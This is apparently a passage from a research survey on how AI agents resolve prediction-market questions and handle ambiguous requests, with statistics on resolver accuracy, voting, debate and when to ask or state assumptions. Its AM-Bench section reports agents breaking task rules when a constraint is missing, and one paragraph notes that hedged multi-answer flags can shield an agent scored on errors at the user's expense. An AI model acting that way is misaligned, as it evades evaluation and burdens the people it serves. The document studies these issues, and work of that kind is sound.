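The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, or 8.7%. The two with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 of these, and on the other 61 only the agent with the different prompt gave a different answer. If all three had used the same prompt, they would probably have disagreed on only about 105 questions, because each of the three pairs would disagree about 70 times and every split among three yes-or-no answers involves two pairs. Varying the prompt therefore exposed more doubtful questions than repeating it would have.

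Opus's answer matched the Gemini majority in 74% of the cases where there was one. The system resolved 436 questions to yes and 1,058 to no, and annulled five.

The expert resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. The system had answered yes once when the answer was no, no once when the answer was yes, and given an answer twice when it should have annulled the question. The researchers estimated the error rate for the whole set as they had estimated the annulment rate, starting with every rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of four errors in 100 is proportional to

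θ⁴ × (1 − θ)⁹⁶.

With a uniform prior, the updated distribution has the same shape. It is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 97, and its mean is

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%.

The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate is slightly above the observed 4% because the uniform prior in effect adds one wrong answer and one right answer to the sample. For comparison, always answering no would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

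### Questions without an available answer

The system's error rate was higher on questions that could not be answered. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions because the necessary data were unavailable, and the system had identified only one of them. It made two mistakes on the other 97, an accuracy of 98%.

Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the totals for the full set also suggest that the system annulled questions too rarely. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions. If 3% had no available answer, it should have annulled about 45. Even at 1.1%, the bottom of the researchers' interval for the annulment rate, it should have annulled about 16.

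Opus made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept the short extracts in Google's results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source. Opus also scored higher on FutureSearch's test of web research, 0.537 to Gemini's 0.463. But Opus received a question only when the Gemini agents disagreed about it, so if all three relied on the same inadmissible extract, their answer was final.

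The prompt may have made this worse. Agents had to resolve each question "to YES or NO", even if they suspected the data did not exist. They could mention that suspicion when listing weaknesses, the only part of the prompt that included a request for reasons to annul the question. Anyone adapting this prompt for verification tasks should offer "cannot be established" as a third answer.

The accuracy of about 95% also applies only to questions that had passed strict checks for clear wording and an accessible source. A user's request has passed no such checks. Suppose that one request in five has no available answer, and that the agent performs as the system did in the expert's sample. Its accuracy would be

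0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 33% = 85%.

This still assumes that the agent has understood the question correctly.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) reused the filtered set but removed 82 more questions, leaving 1,417. They removed any question with ambiguous criteria, a risk of incorrect resolution, or an outcome that people could have known before the question was posted. They don't report how many fell into each group, so the 82 can't be read as a count of the resolver's errors.

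*CruxBench* (September 2026) used a newer resolver, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and searched news articles. It was instructed to return "not resolvable" whenever the evidence was missing, indirect or contradictory, or the criteria were unclear, and it did so for about 8% of 2,344 questions. Human checkers reviewed a sample of about 160 and found 96.9% of the yes-or-no answers correct. The earlier study's system got 95 of 99 yes-or-no answers (96%) right in the expert's sample.

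The two figures are too close to show that permission to decline made the remaining answers more accurate, and they come from different questions. The checkers for *CruxBench* also read the resolver's reasoning, which could have influenced them. Declining spares the user a made-up answer, but the agent may also decline questions it could have answered.

FutureSearch has since released a larger set of 2,386 resolved questions, with a paper to follow.

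### Establishing that something did not happen

Many questions that resolved to "no" required evidence that an event had not happened. One asked whether OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its main sanctions list between 15 October and 31 December 2025, under either of two executive orders. The Gemini agents got this wrong. Bosse and colleagues explain that finding no Google results about such additions does not show that there were none.

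Answering no takes more work than answering yes here. An agent can answer yes as soon as it has found five names that qualify, but to answer no it must check every addition in those eleven weeks for the connection with Venezuela and the executive order, and find fewer than five. *CruxBench* has a simpler example, about whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* magazine in a given period. Two covers are enough for a yes, but a no requires looking at every cover from the period.

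How much an agent can conclude from an empty search depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let h be the chance, before searching, that the event happened, and let s be the chance that the search would find a report of it if it had. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the event happened anyway is

h(1 − s) / (h(1 − s) + 1 − h).

Suppose h is 30%. For an event that every newspaper would cover, s might be 99%, and an empty search lowers the chance that the event happened to 0.4%. For a technical change to a government list, s might be 40%, and an empty search lowers the chance only to 20%. An agent that confidently answered no in the second case would be wrong one time in five.

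The researchers give two examples of the same distinction. News outlets would certainly report a US attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that none occurred. Few outlets would report that the EU or Italy had published a tender for the East African extension of Blue-Raman, an undersea cable, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that neither has.

An agent can roughly estimate s by running the same kind of search for a similar event that it knows took place. For the sanctions question, it could check whether ordinary searches find reports of a few names that OFAC added in September 2025. If they don't, the lack of reports for October to December is weak evidence, and the agent needs a complete record, such as OFAC's dated notices of changes to the list.

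Accuracy scores can hide this weakness. About 70% of the questions resolved to no, so an agent that answers no whenever it finds no reports of an event will usually be right. The researchers also noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to no. A tester would need to look separately at answers about obscure events that did happen to find out whether an agent is checking. The expert's sample had only one wrong no, which is too few to estimate how often this error occurs.

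### Forms, databases and long documents

The sanctions question was also difficult because the evidence was in a database. A search engine finds pages it has already indexed, but the results of a database query usually appear only after someone fills in a form. An agent that relies on search never sees them and may not realise they exist.

Bosse and colleagues found that every agent they had tried except OpenAI's Operator had trouble with content that loads after a click, with forms and search boxes, and with extracting exact values from long PDFs. Long documents cause a different problem from databases, because the agent may find the right file but take the wrong number from it. A statistical report can give the same measure for several years and regions, in both provisional and final versions. An agent that reads only an extract may copy one of these figures without noticing the others.

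The agents still did well overall because most figures people ask about appear in several places. A news article may quote the total from page 212 of a report, so the agent doesn't have to open the report. This works less well for obscure figures, and the researchers saw agents occasionally misinterpret secondary sources.

*CruxBench* examined 50 of the questions that its resolver, which relied on news alone, had declined. In half of them the data were unavailable or not detailed enough, as with one day's revenue for Phantom, a cryptocurrency wallet, which a live dashboard had shown but no news source had kept. Another 32% were about events that nobody could reliably observe or whose absence nobody records, and in 18% the event or the data came too late. The question about *TIME* covers was among the 32%, although anyone with a full set of covers could answer it. Some of the declined questions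 could therefore be checked, though not with the resolver's tools.

The observations about forms and PDFs date from January 2026. Agents have become much better at operating software since then, so forms and clicks are probably less of an obstacle now. But an agent still has to recognise that a search is not enough and that it needs to query the database directly.

### Voting and debate

Kota tested whether several models establish outcomes better together than alone. The study used 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed from May 2025 onwards. A search engine collected up to ten sources for each question, and three models read the same sources. Each model had to answer yes or no and give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

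| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| GPT model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

Weighted voting beat the best single model by one percentage point, or 12 questions, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Kota calls the gain statistically significant, but the reported tests compare the voting methods with each other and with debate, not with a single model.

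Voting would have helped much more if the models had made their mistakes independently. Three independent models that are each right with probability p = 0.82 would produce a correct majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 91%.

The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, so there was often no correct majority to outvote the mistake. The errors were correlated partly because the models shared evidence. For a question about whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, none of the ten sources mentioned him as a host, and all three models wrongly answered no.

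In the debate, each model read the other two models' answers and reasoning and could then change its own answer. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Accuracy was about 76%, and the debate system got about 80 more questions wrong than the simple majority vote. Kota attributes the debate's accuracy to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones, but a net loss of two answers cannot explain a difference of about 80.

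Most of the drop occurred before the debate began. Reversing the recorded changes shows that each model's first answers in the debate experiment were right 75% to 76% of the time, compared with 81% to 82% when the same models worked alone. The debate system used different prompts, which might explain the difference. The experiment therefore shows that debate did not help, but it does not establish that debate reduced accuracy.

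Whether the models agreed was more informative than either way of combining their answers. The table divides the majority-vote results by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
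| Split, higher confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

The first row covers 47% of the questions. Kota proposes settling these automatically and sending the rest to people. When the models disagreed, their confidence was almost uninformative, and the majority was right only slightly more than half the time.

The 97.87% figure may not hold elsewhere. Kota set the confidence cut-off on the same questions used to measure accuracy, so the cut-off still needs testing on new ones. Many questions also shared a market with others, such as separate questions about which of several companies would go public. The 1,189 questions came from only 703 distinct markets, so the evidence is thinner than the number of questions would suggest.

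The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The text calls the GPT model GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap version of GPT-5, but the tables call it GPT-4o. Stronger models that can run their own searches would probably score higher. The search method also caused part of the difficulty. Accuracy was 92.9% for sports but 66.1% for cryptocurrency, where questions often depend on a price at an exact time. A price database would give that price immediately, while a web search may return forecasts or prices from other days.

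The study used Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers. As the dispute over Cardi B showed, careful people can disagree with an exchange about what its rules mean, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Every ruling in the data was a yes or a no, so the study can't show whether the models would recognise questions with no available answer, the kind on which the Gemini agents did worst.

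### What agreement between agents can hide

In Kota's majority vote, 114 of the 203 wrong answers were unanimous. A system that asked for human help only after a split vote would have sent just the other 89 to a person. Disagreement between agents is still usually a reason to re-examine the question.

One unanimous error concerned whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. Each model correctly wrote that a forecast doesn't show that the index reached that level, then answered no. All three answers relied on the assumption that the sources would mention it if the index had passed that level. Adding a fourth model with the same assumption would have increased the agreement without correcting the error.

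Models can even agree on an answer while interpreting the question differently. In another market, the question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, meaning the word in the lyrics. One model took "Star" to be a performer and found nobody of that name on the album. The other two looked for the word and reported that it wasn't there. The vote was a unanimous no, but the correct answer was yes.

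Users learn even less from running one model several times. Wen and colleagues ran each model three times on their 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each gave the same answer all three times on about 96% of them. At least 18 of Qwen's consistent answers differed from the final ruling. A user who took consistent answers as a sign that a question was clear would have missed nearly all of these disputes.

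Answers can also disagree when a question is clear. GPT-4o gave the same answer three times on only 64% of the same questions. Since every model received identical questions, GPT-4o's extra inconsistency must come from the model rather than the wording. Before an agent concludes from a split vote that a question is ambiguous, it should check whether the answers differ because of how the question was interpreted, what evidence was used, or a simple mistake.

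The most direct way to do this is to compare definitions as well as answers. Before searching, each agent can write down what it thinks would count as a yes and which source should settle the question. If the definitions differ, the question may be ambiguous even when every answer is the same. Such differences can be common. *CruxBench* compared pairs of very similarly worded questions written by models. When both questions in a pair contained a numerical threshold, the thresholds matched only 16% of the time. Those models were inventing their own questions, so agents interpreting one user's request would probably differ less.

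If every agent misreads a question in the same way, at least one of them has to consider a different reading, because comparing definitions won't expose the mistake and voting won't correct it. For example, one agent could be instructed to find the most plausible alternative reading and check whether it changes the answer.

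## Deciding whether to answer, ask or flag

An agent that has found a second plausible reading can check both and compare the answers before trying to work out which one the user meant.

### When the readings agree

Suppose a user asks whether two imaginary podcasts, *Harbour Lights* and *Slow Train*, are number one on Spotify, without naming a country. *Harbour Lights* is first on the Top Podcasts chart in every country Spotify covers, so the agent can answer yes without asking which country the user meant, adding at most "in every country". *Slow Train* is first in the United States but 14th in the United Kingdom, so the answer depends on the country and the agent can't ignore the ambiguity.

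The test also works for negative answers. If a show ranks 30th in one country and 41st in another, the answer to "Is it number one?" is no for both. But if the user asks for the show's rank, the answer depends on the country, so the agent needs to know which one the user means.

Readings can differ by chart as well as by country. *Harbour Lights* might lead every Top Podcasts chart and still have no episode near the top of Top Episodes. Someone who asks about a podcast probably doesn't mean the episode chart, so the agent can leave it out. The agent needs some limit on which readings it considers, because an inventive agent can always think of a far-fetched one that changes the answer. A workable limit is to count a reading only if the agent can describe a realistic person who would use those words to mean it.

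Repeating the same search can't replace checking different readings. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from workplace tasks and had agents attempt each altered version several times. The researchers classified 18 of the 233 altered tasks as new tasks, meaning that the agents consistently did a job that fitted the shortened instructions but was not the original one. In their example, deleting the age range from a request for users aged 18 to 34 turns it into a request for all users, and every run agrees because the agents never consider an age limit.

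The agents reliably inferred the missing detail in only 15 of the 233 altered tasks. That proportion is a poor guide to ordinary requests, because the researchers had looked for details whose removal was likely to matter. Different readings of a yes-or-no question are also more likely to lead to the same result than two versions of a long office task, because the question has only two possible answers.

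Checking extra readings takes work, and sometimes it is cheaper to ask first. Let s be the chance that the readings agree, k the cost of checking the extra ones, and c the cost of asking the user. Asking at once costs c. Checking first, and asking only if the answers differ, costs

k + (1 − s) × c.

Checking first is therefore better when k is less than s × c. Switching the country on a chart takes a few seconds, so the agent should do it without asking. If each reading requires a different paid market report, the agent should ask before buying any.

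### Comparing the costs when the answers differ

For *Slow Train*, the agent could answer yes without mentioning the country, ask which country the user meant, or answer yes and say it assumed the United States. The best choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Let p be the probability of the favoured reading and L the loss from a wrong answer. Answering silently has an expected loss of

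(1 − p) × L,

so asking beats a silent choice when (1 − p)L exceeds c. If several readings give the same answer, the agent should add their probabilities together. For example, if the user meant the United States with a probability of 60% and Canada with a probability of 20%, and *Slow Train* led in both, p would be 80%.

A stated assumption gives the reader a chance to notice the mistake. Let d be the probability that the reader corrects a wrong assumption, and r the cost of reading the note. The expected loss is then

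(1 − p) × L × (1 − d) + r.

The table uses the invented values p = 0.8, c = 1, d = 0.7 and r = 0.1. The unit is the trouble of answering one question from the agent, so L = 10 means a wrong answer is as bad as ten such interruptions.

| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Silent choice | Asking | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 |

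With these numbers, silence is best when L is below about 0.7, asking is best when L is above 15, and stating the assumption is best in between. An L of 0.5 might describe idle curiosity, where even a short note would take more effort to read than it saves. An L of 10 might describe a line in a newsletter, and an L of 50 a claim in an advertising contract. An agent that compared only silence with asking would start asking at L = 5, and would ask many questions that a short note could have replaced.

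The calculation leaves out the effort of correcting a wrong assumption, so it slightly understates the expected loss from answering with a stated assumption. If writing back "I meant the UK" takes the user as much effort as answering a question, that loss rises by 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.14. At L = 10 the total is 0.84, still below the loss from asking.

### What the comparison leaves out

An agent rarely knows p, but a rough estimate is often enough. With the other numbers unchanged, stating the assumption is better than asking when L = 10 and p is above 70%, and asking is better when L = 50 and p is below 94%. An agent that can only place p between 75% and 90% would therefore state its assumption at L = 10 and ask at L = 50. The choice is harder when the agent's estimate straddles one of the cut-offs, but the two options are then about equally good.

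Readings that the agent has overlooked are more dangerous, because they make p look higher than it is. Suppose the user in the *Slow Train* example had seen an advertisement calling it the number one true crime podcast and wanted to check that. If the agent asks "United States or United Kingdom?", the user will answer, and neither will notice that the agent is looking at the wrong chart. The user is more likely to notice if the agent instead answers "First on the overall US chart". If the agent does ask, its question should also name the chart it has in mind.

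Asking has drawbacks beyond the few seconds it takes to type a reply. Pu and colleagues distinguish the interruption to the user, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. They recommend asking when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks, but they leave combining the two in a single decision rule to future work.

Delay matters most for a live chart. If an agent asks at 11:50 am which country's noon chart the user meant and the user replies at 3 pm, the noon charts may be gone. The agent should save the chart for every plausible country at noon, whether or not the user has replied.

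In longer tasks, the answer to an agent's question may arrive after the agent has built on the wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such delays by removing a detail from an agent's instructions and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. For one group of tasks, in which agents had to use various online tools, the table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

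| When the agent received the detail | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce should evidently ask almost at once. The researchers conclude that information about the data source stays useful until about halfway through a task, but at that point it raised success only from 33% to 36%, and the samples were small. Their own figures for software repairs contradict their claim that any clarification in the second half is worse than none. Agents that learned of a missing constraint after 90% of the steps succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for agents that never learned of it.

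Checking a chart takes much less time than most of these tasks, and the agent can undo a wrong choice of country by using the menu again. It can therefore check a chart before asking which country the user meant, unless the user wants something built on the answer, such as a report on the American podcast market.

Irreversible actions change the comparison the most. If a "yes" about *Slow Train* automatically triggers a bonus payment to its host, a reader who sees the note afterwards can't prevent the mistake, so d is effectively zero. At L = 50, stating the assumption would then have an expected loss of 10.1, slightly more than saying nothing, while asking would still have an expected loss of 1. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) similarly warns about an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Even an agent that is only checking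 a chart should find out how its answer will be used.

### When there is nobody to ask

Some agents run overnight or pass their answers straight to another program, and an agent can't always determine whether anyone will read its reply. OpenAI pointed out in the same document that a model used through its API can't detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer, and that some developers' software requires replies in a precise format.

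Without the option of asking, the agent can still give a conditional answer, such as "Yes in the United States, no in the United Kingdom". This costs the reader a little more effort but covers more of what the user might have meant. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the user meant the United States with a probability of 80%, the United Kingdom with 15% and somewhere else with 5%, and that reading both answers costs 0.3. If the reader again notices 70% of the time when neither answer fits, the expected loss is

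0.05 × L × 0.3 + 0.3.

That comes to 0.45 at L = 10, less than the 0.70 for a stated assumption. At L = 50 it is 1.05, almost as good as asking. So when a second reading is quick to check, a conditional answer can be the better choice even if the user is available. A conditional answer gets worse as the number of readings grows, since few people want a list of forty countries.

A conditional answer is also useless to a program that accepts only "yes" or "no", and to a person who doesn't know which condition applies. For example, an assistant whose manager told them to find out whether *Slow Train* is number one may not know which country the manager meant. A stated assumption doesn't help that assistant much either, but it at least gives them something to forward.

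The remaining option is annulment, in which the agent reports that the question has no single answer as worded. This is usually the least helpful reply to a person, because the agent knows the rank in both countries but withholds it. Annulment makes more sense when the recipient needs one value, any note attached to it will be lost, and a wrong value is worse than a blank. If a blank causes a loss of b, the agent should leave one when the expected loss from answering, (1 − p)L, is greater than b. With p = 0.8 and L = 50, a blank is better if b is less than 10.

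| Form of flag | Example | Of little use when |
|---|---|---|
| Reading named in the answer | "First on Spotify's US chart" | The user needs another country's result |
| Stated assumption | "Yes, assuming you mean the United States" | Software keeps only the "yes", or the reader can't judge the assumption |
| Conditional answer | "Yes in the United States, no in the United Kingdom" | The recipient needs one value or doesn't know which country applies |
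| Annulment | "The answer depends on the country, which the request doesn't give" | The recipient would have been glad of either answer |

Developers can avoid much of this by giving the agent a place to record its doubts. If a spreadsheet has one column for the answer and another for how the agent interpreted the question, a person can find every row where the agent assumed a country. The agent also needs separate codes for when it can't settle on an interpretation and when it can't find the evidence, because the person fixing the row has to supply a country in the first case and find an old copy of the chart in the second.

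### A report of a chart check

A good report of the *Slow Train* check might read as follows.

> Yes, *Slow Train* was first on Spotify's US Top Podcasts chart for all categories at 16:05 UTC on 12 May. Your request named no country, so I used the one in your account settings. The show was 14th on the UK chart at 16:07 UTC. I viewed both charts on Spotify's podcast charts page without signing in, selecting each country from the menu. Screenshots of both are in the attached folder.

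The opening sentence names the country because people often copy only that sentence. The report gives the reason for choosing the United States so that the user can see if their account settings are out of date. It includes the British result because that is the reading most likely to change the answer. It leaves out Top Episodes and how Spotify calculates its ranks because the user asked about neither.

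The times belong to the agent's own visits, and the screenshots let someone else confirm them after the chart has changed.

For *Harbour Lights*, one sentence would be enough: "Yes, it was first on Spotify's Top Podcasts chart in every country at 16:00 UTC on 12 May." The agent should write "every country" only if it checked them all. If it checked five, it should name them or write "in the five largest markets".

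When an agent can't find the evidence it needs, it should say what it looked for, where it looked and the closest thing it found. For example, it could write that it found no copy of the US chart from 31 March in the Internet Archive or in news reports, and that the nearest copy, from 29 March, had the show in second place. If it writes only "I couldn't verify this", the user has to start the search again.

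### What developers prescribe

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, and calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and so need to do more than interpret specific instructions.

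The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who compared the new text with the old, summarises the guidance in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026): the model should adjust to context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. An agent that remembers a user's Toronto address could thus assume the Canadian chart when the user names no country, but not when the user has asked for the American one.

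In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be substituting its own judgement for the person's. The model may raise a point that the user seems to have overlooked, but it should not treat a prediction of the user's eventual choice as a choice they have already made.

Mowshowitz reports that a model given an ambiguous request should cover all its bases if possible, and seek clarification as needed. Covering all the bases amounts to giving a conditional answer, which suits *Slow Train* well. The model must judge for itself when a question is worth asking. The 2025 version was a little more informative, with an instruction to reason about "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals". This is close to the test of whether the readings agree.

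An earlier version of the Model Spec was more explicit about notes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Guidelines are the weakest level of instruction in OpenAI's system, and in the 2025 version context alone could override them. A user who writes "just yes or no" has arguably overridden this one.

Part of the new guidance could discourage the model from stating its assumptions. Mowshowitz says the model is told to integrate what it knows about a user "silently or naturally" when possible. Adjusting the tone of a reply silently is reasonable, but silently assuming which country's chart the user means is a bad idea, because the user can't correct an assumption they don't know about. Writing "first on the Canadian chart" would reveal the assumption and still sound natural.

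In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. It wants its Claude models to understand a situation well enough to construct any suitable rule themselves, and to find the best action in cases that rules would fail to anticipate. If a user asked about a chart without naming a country, this would mean that Claude weighs the user's likely purpose, the harm a mistake could do and the nuisance of a clarifying question, instead of following a fixed rule about whether to ask.

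Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic has, if anything, widened, with OpenAI still setting out principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. For ambiguous questions the practical difference may be small, because OpenAI also wants good judgement where its instructions don't cover a case. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI takes a purposive approach to interpreting its own text, explaining that the preamble, which gives the document's aims, should help resolve any ambiguity in how the rules apply.

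A tester can tell from a reply whether the agent followed a rule about stating assumptions. An agent that uses its judgement is harder to test but handles odd cases better, such as the assistant relaying a manager's question. Written examples can offer some of both advantages if they cover close calls. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. For charts, a useful example would be one where the user's country differs from the country under discussion.

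Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is evidence of what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic writes in the introduction to the constitution's web edition that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

### The case against frequent flags

An agent shouldn't attach a note to every answer, even if each note adds only 0.1 to the expected loss, because readers get used to notes. Someone who has read fifty notes about time zones that made no difference will probably skip the next one, even if it shows that the agent used the wrong country. If d falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as a result, the expected loss from stating an assumption at L = 10 rises from 0.7 to 1.5, and asking becomes the better option.

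Flags can also help an agent whose developer scores it on errors, while making more work for the user. A reply that covers five readings is hard to mark as wrong, but the user, who delegated the question to save time, now has to choose among five answers.

Asking too many questions causes similar problems. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* compared three sets of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in conversations with a simulated user. The first gave no guidance on ambiguity, the second told the model to ask whenever it detected any, and the third was a more selective prompt that the researchers had refined by reviewing 600 conversations. These are the averages per conversation for search questions that could be read in several ways.

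| | No guidance | Always ask | Selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Length in turns | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 32% | 25% | 39% |

The instruction to ask prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of conversations and filled them with questions the user had already answered. It did less harm on requests to draw charts from data, where it raised the share of faultless conversations from 20% to 30%, close to the 32% achieved with the selective prompt.

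The experiment probably makes assuming look safer than it is. The simulated user corrected every wrong assumption, so d was 1, but a real user may never notice that the answer was about another country. The simulated user also replied immediately and never lost patience, so the experiment also understates the delay and annoyance that asking can cause.

Most objections to flags apply to notes about ambiguities that don't affect the answer, and an agent can avoid writing those by first checking whether the readings agree. Naming the chart in the answer itself takes two or three words and no extra effort from the reader. The agent can then reserve separate notes for cases where another plausible reading gives a different answer, so it would add one for *Slow Train* but not for *Harbour Lights*.

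This reply works well when a question's possible readings rarely lead to different answers. It works less well for a user who follows podcasts professionally and asks ten questions a week whose answers all vary by country, because every answer would need a note. The agent can instead ask that user once which country to use and remember the reply. Spread over ten questions, the burden of asking falls from 1 to 0.1 per question, the same as reading a note. The agent should still name the country in every answer, because the user may one week be writing about a different country, such as Germany.

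## What agents do when a task leaves something out

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on ambiguous requests, but only experiments can show how agents actually handle them. Researchers usually take a clear task, remove or blur part of the instructions, and run agents on both versions. Because the researchers know what the original task required, they can tell when an agent has done something else. In most of these experiments, agents produce something, such as a spreadsheet or a repaired program, rather than check a fact, but the gaps in the instructions are similar.

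### How researchers build incomplete tasks

Pu and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks that cover office work in a simulated software company, repairs to real software, and jobs that require an agent to choose and use online tools. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces of information and sorted the pieces into four types. The table shows the researchers' examples of each type beside comparable requests about a podcast chart.

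| Type of information | Incomplete request | Comparable request about a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what to produce | "Write the summary", with no audience or length | "Look into this show's ranking" |
| Constraint: rules and thresholds | "List top customers", with no measure of "top" | "Is it a top podcast?", with no cut-off |
| Input: where the data are | "Use the latest dataset", with no location | "Is it number one?", with no chart named |
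| Context: background knowledge | "Send the report to the team", with no team named | "Is our show number one?", with no show named |

The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from each task and had agents attempt the altered task several times. They called the missing information outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if at least one attempt succeeded but the attempts ended differently, and benign if every attempt reached the same successful result, which meant agents could work out the missing detail. The final set has 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose these proportions, so the counts don't show how often a missing detail matters in ordinary requests.

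This method has an advantage over asking people whether an instruction looks incomplete, because a gap that looks serious may cause no trouble in practice. But the labels depend on the agents that made the attempts, and a better agent might infer a detail that those agents could not.

When no information was missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at each of the 100 tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts. With one piece of information missing, it succeeded on 60.5% of tasks, and letting it question a simulated user raised that by 13.2 points. With two pieces missing, it succeeded on 38.7%, and questions raised that by 41.9 points. The researchers suggest that questions helped more in the second case because the user had more to tell. But the samples are small, as the percentages imply that only 38 tasks had one piece missing, so the 13.2-point gain represents five tasks.

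The fall from 100% also partly reflects how the researchers selected the tasks. They kept only those that Opus and two other models had already completed, and they made half of the altered versions outcome-critical. Comparing the types of altered task is more informative. When the missing piece was outcome-critical, Opus succeeded on 14% of tasks without questions and 70% with them. When it was benign, Opus already succeeded on 90%, so questions could add little. For example, leaving the country out of a chart question is benign when the show has the same rank in every country.

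### Which gaps do the most damage

*AM-Bench* separates failures to finish the work from cases where an agent finishes it but breaks a rule. It includes 48 adapted tasks, such as setting file permissions and writing sales reports. Each task has seven versions, one complete and six in which a goal, context or constraint is ambiguous or missing. Five models each worked with four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions. Each of the 20 pairings attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

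| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Asked for information | Did both, estimate with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
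| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal lowered the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. An unclear constraint lowered that share by only 2.1 points, but it lowered the share of runs that followed the rules by 73.0 points.

Both figures include failures that weren't due to poor judgement. Some of the agents that didn't finish had sensibly stopped to ask what the goal was, and nobody replied. The rules in the constraint tasks were also partly misleading. In a scheduling task, agents given the version with no constraint were told to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", then marked as failing for opening material that the complete version had prohibited. They could hardly have known not to follow that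 instruction.

The last column estimates what replies would have achieved. For each run in which an agent asked for information, the researchers replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. Let q be the share of runs in which the agent asked, s the success rate of the other runs, and f the success rate on the matching complete tasks. The estimate is

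(1 − q) × s + q × f.

For a missing goal, the reported figures imply that s is about 16.1% and f about 80.4%, so the estimate is

0.68 × 16.1% + 0.32 × 80.4% = 37%.

This assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. Even with these generous assumptions, replies would barely help when a constraint was missing, because agents seldom asked about it.

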